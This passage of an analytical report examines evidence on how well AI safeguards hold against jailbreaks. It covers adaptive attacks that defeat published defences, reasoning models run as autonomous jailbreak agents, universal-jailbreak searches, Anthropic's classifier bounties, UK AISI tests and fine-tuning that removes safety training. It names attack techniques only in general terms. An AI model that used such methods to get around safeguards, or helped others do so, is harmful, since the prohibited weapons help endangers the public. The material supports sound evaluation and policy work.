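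Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve conflicting objectives and may widen the gap between a model's capabilities and what its safety training covered. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Ball and colleagues later proved a similar result for filters under narrower assumptions. Later measurements support the view that capability alone does not bring safety. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the British government's testing of AI systems, Davies reported an R² of 0.097 between capability benchmarks and jailbreak resistance, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation. He attributes the improvements in resistance to engineering investment.

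### Attacks adapted to the defence

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work. Their program appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and changes the string step by step to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The program needs the model's weights to work out which changes are promising, so they ran it on small open-weight models. It elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from one of them, Vicuna. They then tried strings developed on those models against commercial systems whose weights they did not have. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

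Kumar and colleagues designed their certificate to stop strings like these. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch them easily. They are also slow to produce. One standard configuration makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Most newer automated attacks produce ordinary prose.

The more important change since 2023 is that attackers now adapt to the particular defence they face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero success rates for attacks. The original tests had generally used either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. For each defence, the team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack they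 thought most likely to beat it. Their programs generated prompts, scored the target's responses, kept the most promising prompts and repeated the process. Some attacks used the target's weights or a filter's confidence scores, while others used only the target's output. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

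| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel, 95% success for MELON |

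A fixed test can be misleading. The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list, but 96% once the attacks were allowed to change. The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% without it, so secrecy helped somewhat. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either.

Most of these defences guard against prompt injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers are aimed mainly at jailbreaks, so they are more relevant to a weapons prohibition, but they did no better than the others. The best attacks against them succeeded on 98% and 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests. However, the study tested each defence separately in research settings, and a company's whole system might resist attacks better than any single part.

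Nasr and colleagues argue that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, a conclusion Russell would welcome. At most, they say, researchers can try hard to break the defence and fail. Whether they fail also depends on who is attacking. On a subset of the paper's scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively broke every one.

### Language models as attackers

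Building a search program takes expertise, but people can now delegate the attack to a chatbot. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models in writing to jailbreak a target, then left each to conduct a ten-turn conversation without help. They tested nine targets with 70 harmful requests. Three language models, two of them also targets, graded every answer from 0 to 5. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if an answer scored 5, the grade for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

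Their headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer. With all four attackers pooled, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to 2 of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43 and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to only 3, so most of the successes depended on the attackers' conversations.

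The attackers' success varied as much as the targets' resistance. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 63 of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 9, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the target. The successful attackers relied on flattery, gradual escalation and claims of an educational purpose, none of which requires technical skill from the person who starts the conversation.

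Newer models resist such attacks better, though not completely. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1. The attacker was an open-weight model without safety training. It could reach the targets only through their standard interface and received only the text they returned. The benchmark contained 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

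| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that adapts to the target's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt (incomplete runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The last row suggests that Anthropic has largely closed the gaps that Wei and colleagues exploited in 2023 by encoding their requests. The remaining weakness is to plain-language requests with a plausible pretext, which are much harder to filter because honest people make similar requests.

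The search went at most three steps deep, and slightly more than half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. Franco infers that deeper searches bring diminishing returns. That may be right, but results from three steps are weak evidence of what 300 would achieve.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, which illustrates why one version's test results can't be assumed to hold for the next. Anthropic's update reduced some weaknesses, including one in child safety, but a single persuasive rewording became about 18 times more effective. The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and did not use it to rerun the attacks on Fable 5.

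Another complication is that Fable 5 returned no text to 44% of the adversarial prompts in the two attacks that all three models faced. Among prompts that received an answer, the branching search succeeded roughly 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to its refusing more. However, a model that returns nothing to a harmful request has still obeyed the prohibition. Returning nothing would be a problem if the model did the same with harmless requests, but this cannot be checked with a benchmark that contains only harmful ones.

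The benchmark also covers much more than red lines, including copyright infringement, insults and bad financial advice. None of its 55 subcategories is devoted to chemical or biological weapons. An overall success rate of 5% is therefore compatible with a much lower or much higher rate for the requests that matter most.

Cisco obtained higher figures in a comparison published in May 2026. It sells security products, so it stands to gain if customers believe that AI models need extra protection. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco's researchers sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks to 15 closed models. Against GPT-5.4, a low single-digit percentage of single-prompt attacks succeeded, compared with nearly 25% of multi-turn ones. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro,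 and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models.

Amazon's Nova models were an exception, doing better in long conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, about 8%. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of multi-turn attacks in its default mode and roughly half as many in its reasoning mode, so a compliance claim has to specify the settings as well as the model. Like Franco's study, Cisco's included plenty of material that no red line covers, and hate speech and profanity were among the top content types for single-prompt failures. The comparison between single and multi-turn attacks is therefore more informative than the absolute rates, and it agrees with independent researchers' findings.

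### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, ran on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, generated by language models and divided equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

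To generate attacks, the researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as a fictional setting, a false claim of authority or a way to disguise the text. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. Quick screening on a few requests eliminated most of these before the full test. All the models ran on their developers' own servers, where the companies could add filters and monitoring, so the results apply to safeguarded systems rather than the models alone.

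| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

These attacks show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not reliably obey their prohibitions. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok unlocked an entire domain, and FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok at $24.

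The zeros need more care. Suppose that a share $q$ of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for a certain model, and that each trial costs $c$ dollars. A random search will need $1/q$ trials on average, so the expected cost is

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

After 1,000 random trials without a success, the rule of three puts $q$ below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the cost because it is calculated from an upper bound on $q$. (FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for redundant attacks.) But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the test results are compatible with the collection containing anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks.

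The bound also applies only to someone who searches in this way. FAR.AI left out what it calls dynamic attacks, which adjust the prompt in response to the target's answers, because running them against so many requests would have been too expensive. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to defeat 12 defences, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. Franco's results for Fable 5 show how much the omission could matter. Fixed disguises worked 0.04% of the time, while an adaptive search worked on 5% of requests. Those were individual successes on a different set of requests, not universal jailbreaks, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's zero, but they show that a model can resist nearly every fixed attack and still be vulnerable to an adaptive one.

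Grading errors may also have hidden some successful attacks. Human reviewers checked a sample of answers and found that the automated graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all the biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be quite that uniform, because the same graders identified ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Even so, an attack that actually worked on 80% of the requests could easily have scored below the threshold.

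An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. A technique that works on half the questions in a domain isn't universal under FAR.AI's definition, but it could still give a particular attacker the information they lack.

FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety". The result supports the narrower claim that someone choosing at random from this collection of attacks would fail to find a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at least 99.7% of the time. A regulator could use a claim of this kind. Nuclear regulators similarly judge a plant's guards against a specified attacker. FAR.AI's attacker is very weak, with a fixed set of tools and no ability to learn, and FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, which two of the four companies failed to meet.

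The difference between the companies also counts against one version of Russell's argument. If language models were inherently incapable of resisting jailbreaks, similar attacks should have worked on all four systems, but the cost of an attack varied by a factor of more than 200. FAR.AI attributes the better results to several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't stop adaptive attacks. Both findings can hold if layered defences block almost all attacks prepared in advance but not all attacks developed by trial and error.

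### How jailbreaks spread

A jailbreak is text, so once someone finds one, anyone can copy it. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, spread on social media soon after the release of ChatGPT. The user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. Wei and colleagues attribute its success to competing objectives, because the prompt combines many instructions with a demand about how the answer should begin.

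How long a public jailbreak keeps working depends on the developer. The fixed disguises in Franco's study included DAN-style role-play, and three years later the whole group had almost no success against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Timm and colleagues likewise expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They collected ideas from papers, forums and chat servers, then wrote new prompts based on them. Blocking a particular wording therefore delays attackers without blocking the technique.

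Some developers don't appear to block even the wording of known jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own service. It refused every dangerous request they made directly. A jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks of their own, which took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also performed nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

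DeepSeek had received earlier warnings. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model blocked none of them. The company could add filters to its own service, but a jailbreak that works on downloaded copies of V4-Pro will work on those copies for as long as anyone has them.

Jailbreaks developed on one company's model can also work on another's. In an early case, the strings that Zou and colleagues developed on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers suggest this was because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. Models trained on one another's answers may therefore share weaknesses.

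Attacks that work on one model often fail on another, however. FAR.AI used the same collections of attacks on all four flagship models, and none of the hundreds that were universal for Grok or Gemini were universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attack components helped against both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped in some cases but made no difference or weakened the attack in others. Franco found that even three models from the same company had largely different weaknesses. Opus 4.8 was worst on phishing and ransomware, Fable 5 on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation.

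This variety doesn't protect the public much, since people can try another system if one refuses them. But it matters for judging compliance, because each developer has to answer for its own system. A jailbreak on Grok is no evidence that Fable 5 violates a prohibition, and a regulator can't rely on tests of one model to approve another.

### How grading changes the result

All these success rates depend on a person, or more often a program, deciding which answers were harmful. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct. That was reasonable for studying refusals, but an answer can look like a recipe for a weapon and still be useless.

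*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often graders make this mistake. It used 154 answers from an earlier experiment in which models had chosen to give a harmful-looking reply with deliberate errors instead of refusing. StrongREJECT, a grading method from 2024, classified 95.5% of these answers as successful jailbreaks, and four other methods did so for between 57% and 82%. Nobody checked each answer independently, so a few may have been accurate despite the intention, but hardly enough to explain these figures.

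The order of steps causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in ordinary how-to guides so that at least one came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT then rejected only 1.5% of the cases it had originally accepted, even though instructions in the wrong order may not work.

Their own method splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one, checks their order and then judges whether a person could follow the procedure. On three of four public collections of jailbreaks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers that had previously counted as successes. The method is better than its rivals but still not good, since it accepted 42% of the deliberately false answers. Searching the web is also a poor way to check the most worrying answers, which contain correct information that nobody has published.

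Graders also miss successful attacks. About a fifth of the successes that Franco's judges confirmed against Fable 5.1 opened with a refusal or a warning, so anyone who read only the first lines would have marked them as safe. In the cases Franco read in full, these answers generally went on to supply what the attacker wanted. Franco's judges saw only the answers that a faster program had flagged, so they could remove its false alarms but not find successful attacks it had missed. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack program can learn to fool an automated grader, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

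The threshold for how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of model. In the two attacks that all three of Franco's targets faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge out of five was enough and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 had the higher rate depended on the threshold.

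A wrong recipe might not violate a rule against giving detailed, actionable help. Wu and colleagues offer their stricter test to supplement measurements of refusal, and point out that a failure to refuse can breach a developer's policy even when the answer is wrong. A developer who claims compliance because the recipes don't work is relying on gaps in the model's knowledge, and the next version may answer the same prompt correctly.

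## Red-team exercises against deployed safeguards

Programs can repeat an attack thousands of times, but Nasr and colleagues found that people still break defences that programs don't. Companies therefore also pay people to attack their heavily defended chatbots. These exercises usually target the safeguarded system, including its classifiers, so they test the defences a hostile customer of the hosted service would face.

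The outcome of a red-team exercise depends on choices that the organisers make beforehand. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists what organisers should decide and publish, including which version of the model they are testing, with which safeguards, what the attackers are supposed to make it do, and what counts as success. The list also covers who the attackers are, what they are paid, and how much time, computing power and access they get.

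In Anthropic's exercises, red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs detailed, accurate answers to many separate questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only one question isn't enough. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but it is a looser standard than the prohibition, which a single detailed answer would break.

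### From written rules to a pair of classifiers

Anthropic's defence begins with a plain-English document it calls a constitution. The document lists kinds of content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production, and kinds to allow, such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.

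The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of old attacks and ask it to invent new ones. They add harmless text from outside contractors to the training data so that the classifiers learn not to flag ordinary conversations.

Anthropic fine-tunes two language models to act as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message and blocks requests for listed content, as well as messages that try to establish a code that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who hadn't seen the question. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks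 more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework.

A regulator could read such a constitution and argue about where it draws the line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But the classifiers learn from examples of the rules rather than the rules themselves, so someone still has to find out how closely the classifiers follow the rules.

### The first bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Their task was to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the defence was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

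Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. The average payment was therefore about $20 an hour, which is low for specialists, though the chance of earning $15,000 may have mattered more to participants than the average.

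A language model wrote a grading checklist for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six with all their reports pooled.

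Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading checklist than by evading the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others elicited very long answers that earned points through their length. The half-marks standard therefore probably overstates how much dangerous help people obtained.

An apparent universal jailbreak in one report was due to a software fault, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair in a study of classifiers. It would count as a failure under a prohibition on the whole system, because the user received the text.

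Sharma and colleagues also estimate what the best participant's record would mean for a weapon that takes many steps to make. Suppose that each step needs a detailed answer and that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one. The chance of getting all $N$ answers is

$$0.6^N$$

or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, and it needs the caution. It treats the steps as independent, when a trick that works for one step may well work for similar ones, and it doesn't let the attacker keep trying at the step that resists or look the answer up elsewhere.

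The bounty's largest weakness as evidence was that people had failed to break a prototype chatbot that few customers would have tolerated. Anthropic had tuned it for robustness, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service.

### The fall from 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic then built a more usable version by training smaller classifiers, lengthening the list of permitted content and resetting the thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

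The figures Anthropic quotes most often come from an automated test of this version, not from the bounty. The researchers assembled 5,681 attempts to extract answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using techniques they had kept out of the classifiers' training. They had already discarded prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training. With safety training alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to block 86% of the attempts. Anthropic reports that adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%.

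This is a large improvement on a hard set of attacks, and it shows how little safety training contributed by itself. But 4.4% of the 5,681 prompts, about 250, still worked, and an attacker can choose which one to send. The set was also fixed in advance, and defences that do well on fixed lists have often done far worse once attackers adapted. In the defence's favour, no single technique in the set got the model to answer all ten questions.

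In February 2025 Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, and this time participants broke through. The company's later summary acknowledges one universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants in the first bounty had all failed, which would have implied that fewer than 2% of attackers could succeed if those participants had been a random sample of attackers, but they weren't.

### The next generation

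*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the paired classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in coded language. Both attacks exploit the separation between input and output checks. The output classifier can't see the question, so it may not recognise a coded answer, much as one would expect from Glukhov and colleagues' theorem.

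Such attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of postgraduate science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the question. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. A two-stage version reduced the compute by running a small classifier on every conversation and a larger one only on conversations the first found suspicious.

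The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the main model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers at every token. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights trained to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. It costs almost nothing because the main model has already done the calculation. If the probe's score is high, which happened in about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate classifier reads the conversation and the system combines the two scores:

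$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with a separate classifier addresses the problem of safeguards that fail together. On attacks from earlier exercises, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured this correlation instead of assuming independence, as a nuclear regulator would want, but it was still not zero.

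Anthropic tested each safeguard design by giving red-teamers eight questions about weapons. It counted the "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
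| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, for bounties of up to $35,000. The one serious attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% more computation. The refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the improvement over Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design, in the first row, is much smaller.

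The cost savings are certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. If the final version were no more robust than the first, it would still have one or none of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the exercise before testing the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top bounty, and giving participants sample questions with their grading checklists. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the final version's low count more impressive, but they also make the rows harder to compare.

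The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the threshold for "universal". Cunningham and colleagues required success on all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain, and by that standard the 30-hour attack was universal. Under FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75%, the attack would count as universal if it succeeded on seven questions, but not if it succeeded on six.

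The evidence from the two-stage design is more damaging, because whether the system passed would have depended on which group a regulator asked. Participants in that bounty also found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The British government's tests

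The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks commercial systems in partnership with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These attacks extracted prohibited information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The findings show that those systems do not always obey their prohibitions, and they rule out a claim that skilled attackers would nearly always fail.

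The effort needed to bypass safeguards has risen in some cases. AISI attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. It bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known technique. Bypassing the second's took more than seven hours of expert work and a new technique. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

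That number rests on one attack on each system. Suppose that the time to find a jailbreak varies like the wait for a random event. For two equally robust systems, the probability that the second takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

With $r = 42$, this is about 2%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But a true improvement of 5-fold or nearly 400-fold could easily have produced the same two times. AISI also chose the pair to illustrate progress, and part of the gain came from fixing a well-known vulnerability.

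Safeguards have improved unevenly. Some recent systems can still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others take specialists many hours. Open-weight models were jailbroken very quickly, and AISI found that one system answered some prohibited requests without any jailbreak. The same model can also be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other subjects, because some monitors cover only one subject. A company that reports hours of resistance in biology therefore hasn't shown that its model obeys the prohibition on hacking.

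AISI's tests of AI agents support the same conclusion. In 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which people tried to make agents carry out malicious requests. AISI then selected some of the attacks and compared their success rate on each model with the model's score on a standard science test. The weak correlation that Davies reported between capability and resistance to jailbreaks comes from this comparison. Because AISI chose the attacks, their average success rate is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often a new attack would work on any of them.

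Safeguards against hacking have been the weaker ones in AISI's tests of OpenAI's recent models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added layers that resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal numbers and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful, as well as other systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. OpenAI trained the model's own refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that both would be less likely to fail at the same time. OpenAI needs the outer layers because without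 them Sol gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the most severe biology prompts in the company's tests, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI designed its hacking safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes an agent dozens to hundreds of turns, and the company argues that if every turn requires a new jailbreak, the attacker needs far more resources and gets worse results. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

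Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's account, reports that AISI's testers found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, and they appeared not to reduce its performance. OpenAI had set out to prevent exactly this type of attack, and it said it had reproduced and mitigated the ones reported.

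FAR.AI's prepared attacks, by contrast, included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have fixed some vulnerabilities between the two tests, but a simpler explanation for most of the difference is that AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to the target's responses. The experts have also kept up with automation. In February 2026, AISI announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

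### What hours of failed attacks are worth

Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming deserves its place in policy. They studied six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found no agreement on what the activity was for or how to report it. Paid crowd workers with little time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce, which left harder ones untested. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises. Feffer and colleagues argue that it verges on "security theater" for companies to offer such a vaguely defined activity as an answer to every safety concern.

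The criticism applies to some exercises more than others. Anthropic published its attackers' task, pay and estimated hours, the number of attempts, and the definition of a break, which covers much of Feffer and colleagues' list. It understandably withheld some details of the defence. AISI's comparison doesn't name the two systems, so customers can't use it to choose the safer product and critics can't check it.

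The results of even a well-documented exercise can depend on how its instructions are worded. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic and AISI, and had a language model rewrite them for different harms and levels of detail. Another language model followed the resulting 45 versions to produce 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Naming the harm either broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it with intermediate precision. People may respond to instructions differently from the attacking model, but an organiser who wanted a reassuring result might be able to get one by rewording the instructions.

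Even so, attacks are getting harder. A technique that takes a specialist a day is out of reach for many people who could copy a prompt from a forum in 10 minutes. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread. It doesn't claim that safeguards will prevent all misuse. On this view, the hours an expert needs to break a system are a measure of delay, which is useful even if every system eventually breaks.

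A regulator can also specify how much effort a system must withstand, such as ten experts working for a month with a stated budget and full knowledge of the design. Developers can fairly object that testers often have advantages over real attackers. Anthropic's participants, for example, learned which answers had passed, whereas a novice might not know a correct recipe from a wrong one. OpenAI relies on bans to slow attackers down, and an exercise does not test that protection if participants can continue after thousands of blocked requests. But a real attacker may also have more time and money than a tester, and a technique worth more than $35,000 to keep secret.

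The figures so far are low for a prohibition on helping with mass murder, since thirty hours is less than a working week. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts but has not measured this, and a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has found. The time to the first break matters less if the developer can quickly detect and repair it. For example, if one full-time attacker finds a new technique every four working days and the developer takes two weeks to close each hole, the attacker will almost always have a technique that works. With repairs that take an hour, the attacker will seldom have one for long enough to finish a weapon that needs weeks of advice.

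## Experiments in which fine-tuning removes safety training

A developer can repair a safeguard quickly only while it controls the model. Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$, so the developer has tested a different model from the one the attacker uses. How much this matters depends on how much the weights must change to restore the prohibited behaviour.

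### Ten examples and twenty cents

Removing safety training took very little fine-tuning in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat. They could change GPT-3.5 Turbo only by uploading examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whereas Meta had published Llama 2 Chat's weights. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

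| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 inoffensive examples that teach obedience (highest rate reached) | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
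| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Both companies had used thousands or millions of examples in safety training.

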